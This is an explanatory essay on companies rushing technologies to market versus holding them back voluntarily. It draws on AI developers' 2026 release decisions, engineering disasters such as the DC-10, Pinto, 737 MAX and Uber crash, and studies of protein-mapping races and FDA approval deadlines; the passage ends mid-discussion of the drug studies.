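# Racing to market and voluntary restraint: when companies hold back new technology without being made to

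## What counts as rushing a technology to market, and what counts as restraint?

Companies that develop a new technology have to decide how long to test it before they sell it. While they test, a competitor may reach customers first. Makers of aircraft, cars, drugs, chemicals and nuclear reactors have all faced this choice, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face it now. Some companies release a product before anyone understands its dangers. Others hold back, occasionally at considerable cost, although no law requires it. Rushing and restraint are both harder to recognise than they sound, because each depends on a company's reasons and on what it would have done in other circumstances.

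### Two firms and three months

Suppose two firms have each finished a driver-assistance system for cars. Each can release it now or test it for three more months. The market will yield $100 million in profit. If the firms release at the same time they split it evenly, but a firm that arrives three months ahead takes $80 million and leaves $20 million. Skipping the extra tests costs a firm an expected $15 million in recalls and lawsuits. It also costs pedestrians and other drivers an expected $40 million in injuries for which the firm will never pay. The figures are invented, and they give these profits in millions of dollars:

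| | Firm B tests | Firm B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A tests | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 65 |
| Firm A releases now | A 65, B 20 | A 35, B 35 |

Whatever B does, A earns $15 million more by releasing now, and the same is true for B. So both release now, and each earns $35 million instead of the $50 million each could have earned if both had waited.

This is a race, a term that *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses for a competition to develop a technology in which the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first. It is also a rush to market, meaning that the firms release earlier, or with less testing, than they would without rivals. A lone firm would collect $100 million either way and lose $15 million by skipping the tests, so it would test. A firm that would skip the tests even without rivals is careless, but it isn't rushing.

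The table leaves out the $40 million in injuries. Economists call such a cost an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the firm and its customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of more than 8,000 Volkswagens recalled in 2018 for a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. If courts made our two firms pay for the injuries, releasing ahead of a patient rival would bring in $25 million instead of $65 million, and neither firm would want to do it. Askell and colleagues think drug companies, which also gain from speed, generally don't race to the bottom on safety for a similar reason. Regulation, liability and the market make those companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

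The two firms also have a collective action problem, because both would gain if both held back, but each has an incentive not to. Under an older definition, such a problem exists only if each firm benefits from not holding back regardless of what the others do. Askell and colleagues require only that each firm benefit given what it expects the others to do, so their definition includes a firm that would willingly wait if it trusted its rival but rushes because it doesn't. Collective action problems can benefit others, as a price war benefits customers.

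If B tests and A releases anyway, A is a free rider, a firm that benefits from others' restraint without practising it. A makes 65 instead of the 35 it would have made if B had also skipped testing.

Much of this result depends on the early firm taking $80 million. If it could take only $60 million, releasing first would bring in $45 million, less than the $50 million from waiting, and both firms would test. Releasing first earns more than waiting only when the early firm can expect to take more than $65 million. A lasting gain from being first is called a first-mover advantage, and it does not always exist. Latecomers can build on the leader's research, learn from its customers and wait until the rules are clearer. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at the AI developer OpenAI when they wrote the paper, concede that the advantage in AI may be weak and describe their analysis as one of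 the more pessimistic scenarios. They add that an AI race may have no finish line, only a lead that a company has to keep defending. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more broadly that competition does not always reduce safety. Liability, coordination and the rewards of reliability can all change the result, so anyone who blames a particular lapse on competition has to show that competition reduced safety in that case.

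### Holding back, and what only looks like it

Voluntary restraint means delaying, limiting or withholding a profitable product because of its risks to others, when no law requires it. In the example, a firm that tests to protect the pedestrians gives up $15 million, whatever its rival does.

In April 2026 Anthropic, another American AI developer, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests, gives these abilities as the main reason for not releasing it generally. This is an example of withholding, in which a company keeps a working product from the public. A footnote in the card adds that Anthropic's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards, did not require the decision.

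Anthropic did give the model to some partners that maintain important software, under terms that limited them to defensive security work. This is restricted access, in which a developer selects the users and sets conditions that it can withdraw. The developer can still charge for access. Anthropic set a price for these partners of $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and $125 per million output tokens.

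Nine weeks later the company put a model of the same class, Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By June, the apparent withholding in April looked like a delay, so how one labels a case can depend on when one looks. Some writers would not count this case as restraint. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, reserves the term for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment. That definition suits the history of weapons programmes better than companies, which seldom promise never to sell something.

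Staged release makes a product available in steps, to more users or in stronger versions, with a check between steps. A firm can also withdraw a product already on sale, and rivals can agree to hold back together. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a statement with OpenAI that comes close to such an agreement. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and both companies restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. The statement does not bind either company to stay silent if the other speaks. The companies are also holding back knowledge rather than a product, so it is hard to say how much profit they have given up.

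Companies keep many products off the market for reasons unrelated to other people's safety. If our firm spends its three months repairing a system that will not switch on, it is finishing the product. If it waits because dealers report no interest, it is avoiding a loss. If a regulator demands three months of tests, the firm is obeying the law, even if it does so willingly.

Observers can easily mistake obedience for restraint. In June 2026 Anthropic took Mythos and Fable offline because the US Commerce Department had imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using the models. Anthropic disputed the order but had to comply, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) describe in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. To customers, the withdrawal must have looked like a cautious recall.

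### When an official asks

Later that month, as OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to start with a small set of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The Information, which broke the story, noted the similarity to Anthropic's limited preview of Mythos in April. The two launches looked much the same from outside, but the companies had different reasons for limiting them.

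Formally, OpenAI was free to refuse. On 2 June, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It invites developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release (90 in an earlier draft) and rules out any mandatory licence or clearance, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* explains. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for the full launch, a White House official objected that no such permission existed and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies."

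In practice, OpenAI's choice looked less free. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). The Commerce Department had forced a competitor's best models off the market only weeks before, so refusing was obviously risky. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, whom Roytburg and Nolan quote, said the government was turning its existing powers into "effectively a backdoor licensing regime."

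OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives several reasons for limiting the model's initial release. It attributes the limited preview to the government's request. It later attributes the "phased release" to uncertainty about how people might misuse the model, even though Sol had not crossed OpenAI's critical threshold for cyberattack ability. It also gives a commercial reason, calling the arrangement the strongest path to broader availability within weeks, but objects to such a process becoming the long-term default. The general launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

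Those 13 days technically meet the definition, since no law required them. But they are weak evidence that OpenAI would have held back without being asked, and somewhat better evidence of how much a government can get by asking. The cryptography findings raise the same problem to a lesser degree, because Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. A firm may also hold back without any request because it expects the government to impose rules if the industry does not act first. The threat of regulation can produce real caution, but that caution may fade if the threat does.

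### A test for the motive

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, collects cases that meet two conditions. Some actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology, and it did not pursue the technology because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect it. Our firm would qualify if it tested for three more months because of the $40 million in injuries to strangers, but not if it did so out of fear of the $15 million in recalls and lawsuits, since it would then be protecting itself.

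The test is looser than the definition of voluntary restraint because a case can pass even if the company that lost the business did not choose to hold back. The project also covers risks that the decision-maker "does not believe in", so the concern can be someone else's, such as a regulator's. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. In each case, outside opponents, legislators or ethics boards played a large part in stopping the work.

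The condition about value is hard to check, because a technology can be worth a fortune to society without any single company standing to collect it, in which case no company had much temptation to resist. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says the temptation in its cases may have been nearer $10 billion or nearer $1 trillion, and gives this uncertainty as the biggest reason to doubt that they show strong resistance. AI products should be easier to judge, because the developer sells them itself. Anthropic could clearly have earned more from Mythos by offering it to everyone, but its motive for not doing so is less clear. The harm it described would have fallen mostly on other people's computers, but a wave of attacks that investigators traced to Mythos would have hurt Anthropic too, and outsiders can't tell how much each consideration mattered.

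### Missing records and missing comparisons

Restraint is harder to document than haste. A product that injures people leads to lawsuits, inquiries and news reports, but one that a manager quietly cancels may leave only an internal memo, or no record at all. Years later, it can look like something that never worked. The existing lists of cases are therefore thin. AI Impacts has investigated three cases and names eleven other kinds of plausible case, from airships to fracking, that it has not studied. Maas has gathered about 160 candidates for delay or restraint and says that many of them need much more analysis.

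The record probably omits many instances of restraint, and the ones it includes are skewed because companies have reason to publicise caution that reflects well on them. Anthropic published more than 240 pages about a model that most people could not use, while few abandoned products are documented in anything like that detail. Information is missing even about current cases. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing AI models in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders cannot check what developers are volunteering for. Anthropic and OpenAI are also withholding the exact dates of their cryptographic discoveries.

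Even with better archives, nobody could observe what would have happened without the race. The driver-assistance example gives the profits, so anyone can work out what a lone firm would do. Real firms rarely write down what they would have done without competitors, and may not know. The benefits of holding back are hard to establish for the same reason. If a company withholds a dangerous product and no disaster follows, the restraint may have worked, or the danger may have been smaller than the company feared. A rival may also release something similar and undo the effect. By late June 2026, less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI was describing Sol as competitive with it on one test of the ability to exploit software flaws. Whether withholding Mythos Preview protected anyone depends largely on how many flaws the partners repaired in the meantime and what attackers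 would have done with the model during that time.

Researchers can partly substitute for the missing comparison by comparing firms that have many rivals with firms that have few, or by running an artificial race with volunteers in a laboratory. Either way, they have to assume that competition is the only difference that matters between the two groups, but firms with few rivals also tend to differ from the rest in size, age and wealth.

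## What happened when firms raced to sell first?

A disaster is one of the few occasions when outsiders can read a company's internal records, because courts and accident investigators can demand schedules, test results and emails. These sometimes show what managers would have done without a rival. Such records exist for the DC-10, the Ford Pinto, the Boeing 737 MAX, the Samsung Galaxy Note 7 and Uber's self-driving cars, though they vary a good deal in quality. Every case also has another possible cause, such as bad engineering, weak regulators or ordinary cost cutting, which can hurt people even when firms aren't racing.

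### The DC-10's cargo door

In the early 1970s three American manufacturers were selling wide-body jets. Boeing's 747 was the largest. McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 and Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, which both had three engines, competed for much the same orders. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, people called the contest the "Jumbo Wars". Many believed that the market would not support three models, so each manufacturer had strong reason to avoid any fault that would put buyers off. The DC-10 entered service in August 1971, about eight months before the TriStar.

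On 12 June 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew off near Windsor, Ontario, at almost 12,000 feet. A ground worker who forced the door's handle could bend a rod in the locking mechanism and make the door look locked when its latches had not fully closed. When the door blew off, air rushed out of the hold, and the higher pressure in the cabin pushed part of the floor down onto the control cables beneath it. The crew steered with the engines and landed, and all 67 people aboard survived.

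The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot give orders, recommended a lock that nobody could force and a way to protect the floor from a sudden loss of pressure. The FAA drafted an airworthiness directive, which airlines must obey, but never issued it. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009), the head of the FAA and the president of the Douglas division agreed to do without one. McDonnell Douglas instead sent the airlines service bulletins, which had no legal force.

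The manufacturer and the regulator both knew about the door, as did Dan Applegate, an engineer at the subcontractor Convair. Fifteen days after Windsor, he wrote a memo predicting what would happen if the design didn't change. MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981* (2026) reports that the memo never went to McDonnell Douglas and came to light only when lawyers searched the files.

On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door about ten minutes after leaving Paris. This time the collapsing floor cut the cables to the tail. The aircraft hit a forest 77 seconds later and all 346 people aboard died. McDonnell Douglas had recorded fitting a plate to stop anyone forcing the handle, but investigators found no plate on the door.

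The French commission of inquiry blamed the door's design and the incomplete modification, and complained that after Windsor "no efficacious corrective action had followed." It wanted regulators to use mandatory directives in future, whatever they cost. *Visit of FAA DC-10 Experts* (1974), a State Department cable, records that FAA officials had already conceded to Turkish officials that April that, in retrospect, the agency should have required the changes. The commission did not list competition among the causes, and the FAA's account treats the Jumbo Wars as background.

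The race explains the quiet repair better than it explains the bad door. A public directive in June 1972 would have drawn attention to a serious defect in a ten-month-old aircraft just as Lockheed's alternative was arriving. But this explanation is inferred from the timing, and the FAA could have refused to handle the repair quietly. Any special hurry at McDonnell Douglas probably had little to do with the weak floor, because in 1975 the FAA ordered modifications to the floors of the TriStar, the 747 and the Airbus A300 as well. Repairs can also be slow without a race. In 1989, when the 747 had been in service for 19 years, one lost a cargo door near Honolulu and nine passengers were swept out to their deaths. The NTSB criticised Boeing and the FAA for responding too slowly to a similar incident two years earlier.

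Even a directive might not have saved the Turkish aircraft. The FAA points out that the maintenance records already wrongly showed the work as complete.

### The Ford Pinto, with and without its myths

Ford launched the Pinto in September 1970 to win back buyers from Volkswagen and the Japanese manufacturers. It aimed to build a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. The popular version of the car's history comes from *Pinto Madness*, which Mark Dowie published in the magazine Mother Jones in 1977. According to Dowie, Ford cut a development programme that normally took 43 months to 25. He wrote that Ford's own crash tests showed a rear impact could rupture the fuel tank, but the factory tooling was already under way. In his account, Ford then calculated that compensating burn victims would cost less than fitting an $11 part. He put the deaths at 500 or more.

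Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three teenagers burned to death in a Pinto in 1978. Richard Epstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, describes the hostile publicity before the trial, including the allegation that Ford had acted with "undue haste" to sell a car that met both limits. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980.

Gary Schwartz, a law professor in Los Angeles, checked the trial records and accident statistics for a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*, and found that much of the popular story was inaccurate. Federal investigators had counted 27 deaths in Pintos that caught fire after a rear-end collision, far fewer than 500. The notorious memo that weighed the price of a part against the value of human lives was about fuel leaks when vehicles roll over, not rear-end collisions, and it was not specific to the Pinto. Ford had prepared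 it for regulators and used their own figure for the value of a life, about $200,000. In 1975 and 1976, Pintos made up 1.9 percent of the cars on American roads and were in 1.9 percent of fatal accidents involving fire. Counting deaths of every kind, the Pinto had a better record than the Volkswagen Beetle or the Toyota Corolla, two competing imports.

The car-history blog Automobile and American Life (2016) similarly concludes that the Pinto was not exceptionally safe but was no outlier. Some of Ford's defenders go further. A Ford manager who asked not to be named told a WardsAuto columnist that exploding Pintos were a myth, and cited Schwartz as the authority. Schwartz did reject the idea that the car was a firetrap, but he also found that it did somewhat worse than other small cars in fires after rear-end collisions, the kind of accident that made it famous.

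The evidence also partly supports the claim that Ford rushed the Pinto. In 1981 a California appeal court upheld damages for a boy who had been severely burned in one, and it called the car a "rush project" in which styling came before engineering. The styling required the tank to sit behind the rear axle, with only nine or ten inches of space to absorb a crash. European and Japanese manufacturers preferred to put a small car's tank above the axle. The court accepted that prototypes had leaked fuel when hit at 21 miles an hour, so people at Ford knew of the weakness before the launch. It also accepted that about $15 of changes per car would have made the tank safe at well over 30 miles an hour.

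The rush to launch cannot explain why Ford left the tank unchanged afterward. Ford kept selling the design through the 1976 model year and improved it for 1977, when a federal standard for rear impacts took effect. It recalled 1.5 million of the older cars in 1978. If Ford had only run out of time in 1970, it could have made the repair in 1972. Cost cutting and the lack of a federal rule fit these dates better. Competition still contributed to the deaths, since imports helped set the price Ford had to match, but it did so mainly through price and less through the launch date.

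### The Boeing 737 MAX and a call from American Airlines

Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing single-aisle jet with new engines, in December 2010 and promised airlines up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. A month later James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees that he saw no compelling case for putting new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. He said Boeing would probably build an entirely new small aircraft for the end of the decade.

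That spring the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years, called Boeing's chief executive to say he was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. By the end of August Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines. One analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft. This history comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which obtained some 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

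The new engines were larger, and the 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. Boeing corrected for it with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used readings from only one sensor, although the aircraft had two.

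Managers hung up a clock that counted down to milestones such as the first flight. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the testing of the aircraft's electronics to save money, and it considered cutting another 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours in a simulator. The next year it turned down an engineer's request for a backup speed indicator, partly because of the cost and partly because the change might have required simulator training for pilots, which the programme had promised to avoid. In March 2016 engineers gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speeds, but Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Within hours of Boeing approving that change, FAA officials who had not heard about it gave the company permission to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

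Several people at Boeing had noticed the danger. In 2015 an employee whom the FAA had authorised to check designs on its behalf asked whether the failure of one sensor could set MCAS off. After a test flight in 2016 another engineer asked whether the system's ability to activate repeatedly was a safety problem. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic." Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will react in four seconds. Yet the chief project engineer told the committee that when he approved the 2016 redesign he did not know that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or what had happened in the simulator.

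Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 189 and 157 people, 346 in total. A diver also died while searching for the Lion Air victims. By January 2020, Boeing estimated its losses at nearly $19 billion.

The committee puts more weight on the race than any other inquiry into the five cases does. It describes "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo and says that efforts to control costs and stay on schedule endangered passengers on several occasions. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That objection is weaker against the internal emails in the report than against the descriptive language around them.

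Albaugh's speech is unusually good evidence of what Boeing would have done without pressure from a rival. The company leaned towards a new aircraft until it faced losing American to Airbus, and the plan it then adopted created the handling problem that MCAS was meant to solve. The race is therefore a large part of the reason MCAS existed. It explains less well why MCAS was so badly designed, since Boeing had enough time to connect a second sensor in the almost six years between launch and certification.

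Boeing also had enough money to spend $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019. Former employees told the committee that the company had begun to put finance ahead of engineering after its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas. The NTSB had also found flawed safety assumptions and poor FAA oversight behind battery fires on the 787, which Boeing had started years before the A320neo existed. The race most likely put more pressure on a company that already had bad habits and whose regulator had delegated much of its checking to the company itself.

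### The Samsung Galaxy Note 7

Samsung released the Galaxy Note 7 in August 2016, a few weeks before Apple's iPhone 7. Within days, owners were reporting that their phones had caught fire. *Samsung's Official Note7 Investigation Concludes Battery Was the Cause of Fires* (MacRumors, 2017) repeats rumours that Samsung had pushed its suppliers to meet tighter deadlines so that it could beat Apple to market, causing them to make critical mistakes. No published finding confirms these rumours, though they may well be true.

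What followed is better documented. Samsung recalled 2.5 million phones in September, blamed the batteries and put the phone back on sale that month with batteries from a different supplier. Those caught fire too, and Samsung discontinued the phone in October. The Next Web's *Samsung blames Note 7 fires on two battery issues* (2017) explains that the two batteries had unrelated defects. A design flaw in the upper right corner of the original battery bent the electrodes until they short-circuited, while the replacement had faulty welding. Samsung attributed the trouble partly to the rush to replace the original phones, according to MPR News' *Samsung pins blame on batteries for Galaxy Note 7 fires* (2017).

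No internal warning from before the Note 7's August launch has become public. By September Samsung knew that a bad battery could set the phone on fire, yet it took only a few weeks to introduce a substitute. Dozens of phones overheated. The damage was mainly financial. MPR News puts the losses at more than $2 billion, while the BBC's *Samsung confirms battery faults as cause of Note 7 fires* puts them at $5.3 billion.

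Samsung ran the main inquiry itself. AP's *Samsung* (2017) describes how 700 researchers and engineers tested more than 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries until they reproduced the fires. Three outside firms, UL, Exponent and TÜV Rheinland, investigated separately, and executives from all three joined Samsung to announce the results (Samsung, 2017). These findings are good evidence of how the batteries failed. But a company investigating its own product has little reason to dwell on whether its executives set an unreasonable deadline, so the findings are poor evidence about the launch date.

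Of the five cases, this one gives the least support to the idea that a race between rivals caused the harm. Samsung might have bought a battery with a design flaw even without competition from the iPhone, because suppliers also make mistakes when they aren't rushed. The second failure is easier to blame on haste, since a longer trial might have exposed the bad welds before the phones reached customers. But by then Samsung was hurrying to rescue a recalled product, and beating Apple was at most one of its reasons.

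### Uber's self-driving cars in Tempe

By early 2018 Uber was losing a great deal of money, much of its revenue went to drivers, and many observers thought its future depended on replacing them. Fortune (2018), citing the New York Times, reported that Uber planned to offer a driverless service in Arizona by December. But Uber was far behind its competitors. Human operators in its cars were struggling to go 13 miles without intervening. Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, was averaging about 5,600 miles in California, and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise about 1,250, according to an Ars Technica article on The Lowdown Blog (2018). These figures come from different states and roads, so the exact gap is uncertain, but traffic is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

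On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and discarded her previous positions whenever it changed the classification. It also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it predicted a collision. Uber had programmed it to wait one second at that point before braking, to avoid sudden stops for false alarms, and not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash. The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour when it hit her.

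Uber's converted Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber switched this off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the accident. Its system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

Uber relied instead on the person in the driver's seat. Until the autumn of 2017, each car had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events. Uber cut this to one, saying that a new tablet had made logging simpler and that the change let it put more cars on the road. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. It rarely checked the videos from inside its cars, although it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in less than a year.

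Business Insider reported that some employees had worried about the move to one operator, while staff were anxious to impress the chief executive on a test ride planned for April. Robbie Miller, a manager at the company, had emailed senior executives about how often the cars had accidents, according to *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018). The month in the headline is wrong.

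The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. Its statement of the cause does not mention competition. Arizona had attracted testing by imposing very few requirements. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the state's oversight committee met only twice and felt that many other states' laws "stifled innovation".

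Waymo and Cruise were in the same race and neither had killed a pedestrian, but there is still a reasonable case that the race contributed to Uber's crash. Uber said that it had halved the crews to run more cars, and a company needs more cars mainly if it wants results sooner. The technical problem it gave as its reason for disabling Volvo's brakes was real, but Uber solved it within nine months of the crash, largely by changing the frequency of its own radars. It could have done that before Herzberg died if it had been willing to wait. The evidence can't show how much of the hurry came from competition with Waymo and Cruise and how much from Uber's losses, which would have put pressure on it even without competitors.

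### What the five cases share

In these cases, somebody generally understood the danger or had good reason to. Applegate, Ford's test engineers, the Boeing employee who asked about the sensor and Miller at Uber all had the relevant facts before the deaths. Samsung had already recalled phones because some had burned before it sold the replacements. The damage came from how companies handled these warnings. Acting on one meant a delay, a higher price or an embarrassing announcement, all of which a competitor could exploit. This suggests that more research before release would not have been enough unless someone had the authority to act on the results.

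The fixes were also small compared with the harm: a metal plate, $15 of changes to a car, use of a second sensor already on the aircraft, a few more weeks of battery tests and another person in the passenger seat. In every case except Samsung's, for which there is no comparable public inquiry, an official body had either trusted the company to handle the problem or had no rule covering it. The effects of competition and weak oversight are hard to separate, because a strict regulator would have imposed the same delay on every competitor.

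The evidence that a race caused the harm is strongest for the 737 MAX, where Boeing changed its plans under pressure from Airbus and from its own biggest customers, and weakest for the Note 7. For the DC-10, the Pinto and the Uber car, competition probably made matters worse, but cost cutting or poor management might have led to similar harm without it. Hindsight also makes the companies look guiltier, because large engineering projects produce many worried emails and investigators rarely look for them in projects that turn out well.

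These cases can't show how often racing causes harm, because they are famous for ending badly, and any set of cases chosen that way will be full of harm. Lockheed, Airbus and Apple raced McDonnell Douglas, Boeing and Samsung, respectively, without a comparable disaster to their own products, and nobody has counted the hurried launches that hurt no one.

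## Does competition measurably make products less safe?

To look beyond famous disasters, economists and political scientists have compared hundreds or thousands of products at once, including those that harmed no one. Difficult products may attract more rivals, so the better studies look for differences in pressure unrelated to how risky the products already were, such as those created by a legal deadline or a quirk in a testing rule, or those between people who had reason to hurry and people who did not.

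### Racing to map proteins

The closest study of an actual race is about scientists rather than companies. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) analysed about 20,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores its entries on objective measures such as the finest detail the experiment could resolve. These scores measure how well a team did its work, however important the protein is.

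A team that keeps working gets a better structure but is more likely to see another team publish first. Important proteins attract more teams, so Hill and Stein expected teams to stop work on them sooner. (A review on the law site Jotwell mentions a similar worry about patents, where rewarding whoever files first may discourage inventors from refining their inventions.) To measure importance, they predicted how many citations each structure would receive, using only facts that a team could have known before it started. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

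Teams raced each other on about 10 percent of the promising structures, compared with 6 percent of the unpromising ones. Teams finished the promising structures two and a half months sooner, but the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly the difference between an average structure and one in the bottom quarter.

Important proteins might also be harder to work on. But adjusting for the size of the protein reduced the effect by only about a tenth, and the same lead researchers did worse work on their more promising projects. The best check uses structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to map as many different proteins as possible. They publish papers on 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists, so they have less reason to fear a rival. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the quality of their structures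 should have fallen just as steeply as the proteins became more important, but it fell less than half as steeply. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition and estimate it at 0.4 standard deviations of quality and just over four months of work.

One result fits this account less well. Teams that had actually been in a race finished about five months sooner than others, but the quality of their work was practically the same. Hill and Stein reply that teams hurry because they fear a rival, whether or not one exists, so actual races are a poor measure of that fear. They therefore looked at human proteins, which attract more competition than those of other species, probably because of their medical uses. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and the quality of the work on them was 0.2 standard deviations lower. The reply is plausible, but the conclusion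 then depends on human proteins being no harder to map well in ways that the available data don't capture.

Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists to imagine a project. They told some that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and told others that almost certainly no one else was. Those who expected a rival planned to submit in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. Yet they planned only 3.4 percent fewer quality checks, so they seem to have believed they could save a third of the time with little loss of quality. Only about one in ten of the biologists answered. Replies from more than 8,000 researchers, most in other fields, showed a similar pattern.

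A poor structure may be useless for designing a drug, but it doesn't injure anyone. About 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories were too coarse for drug design by one common standard. Later teams redo many of the important structures and eventually recover most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. A defective car or drug may hurt people before anyone corrects it.

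### Drugs approved at the last minute

Drugs allow a more direct measure of harm, because regulators record safety problems after a drug goes on sale. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return has promised to decide on most applications by a set deadline. The limit for ordinary drugs was 12 months at first and later ten, with six for urgent ones. Approvals now cluster just before these deadlines. If reviewers approve some drugs to avoid being late, those drugs should have more safety problems once they are on sale.

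Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied 337 new drugs. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. The odds that a drug would later receive a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, were 3.3 times as high for last-minute approvals. The odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high, but that estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error running from about 1.5 to about 30 times.

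The paper suggests that the damage may happen in the final weeks of review, when the FDA consults outside experts and finalizes the label's wording. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee, and in 2003 FDA staff complained to government inspectors that they had to rush the labels.

The numbers have been in dispute from the start. Carpenter published a similar finding with other co-authors in March 2008, and the FDA pointed out mistakes in it. According to his corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15 percent of 88 last-minute drugs later had severe safety problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few errors could change the result noticeably. Carpenter admitted that he had missed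 four or five black-box warnings and said that the FDA had missed many too. An FDA official also objected that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter counted 28 percent, so the two sides apparently disagreed even about which drugs were last-minute approvals.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later repeated the 2012 analysis, correcting what they considered clear errors and adding other plausible causes, and the link between deadlines and safety problems was no longer statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist at the time of the original dispute, so the critics were hardly neutral, but Carpenter was also defending his own work. A finding that loses statistical significance after this kind of correction is weak evidence on its own.

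It does have some independent support. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that regulators approve far more drugs in December than in any other month. December accounts for 15 percent of approvals in the United States and 21 percent in a group of European and Asian countries, while an even spread would be about 8 percent. Approvals also jump before Thanksgiving in the United States and before the Lunar New Year in Asia. No law sets these deadlines, and officials seem to want to finish pending work before a break.

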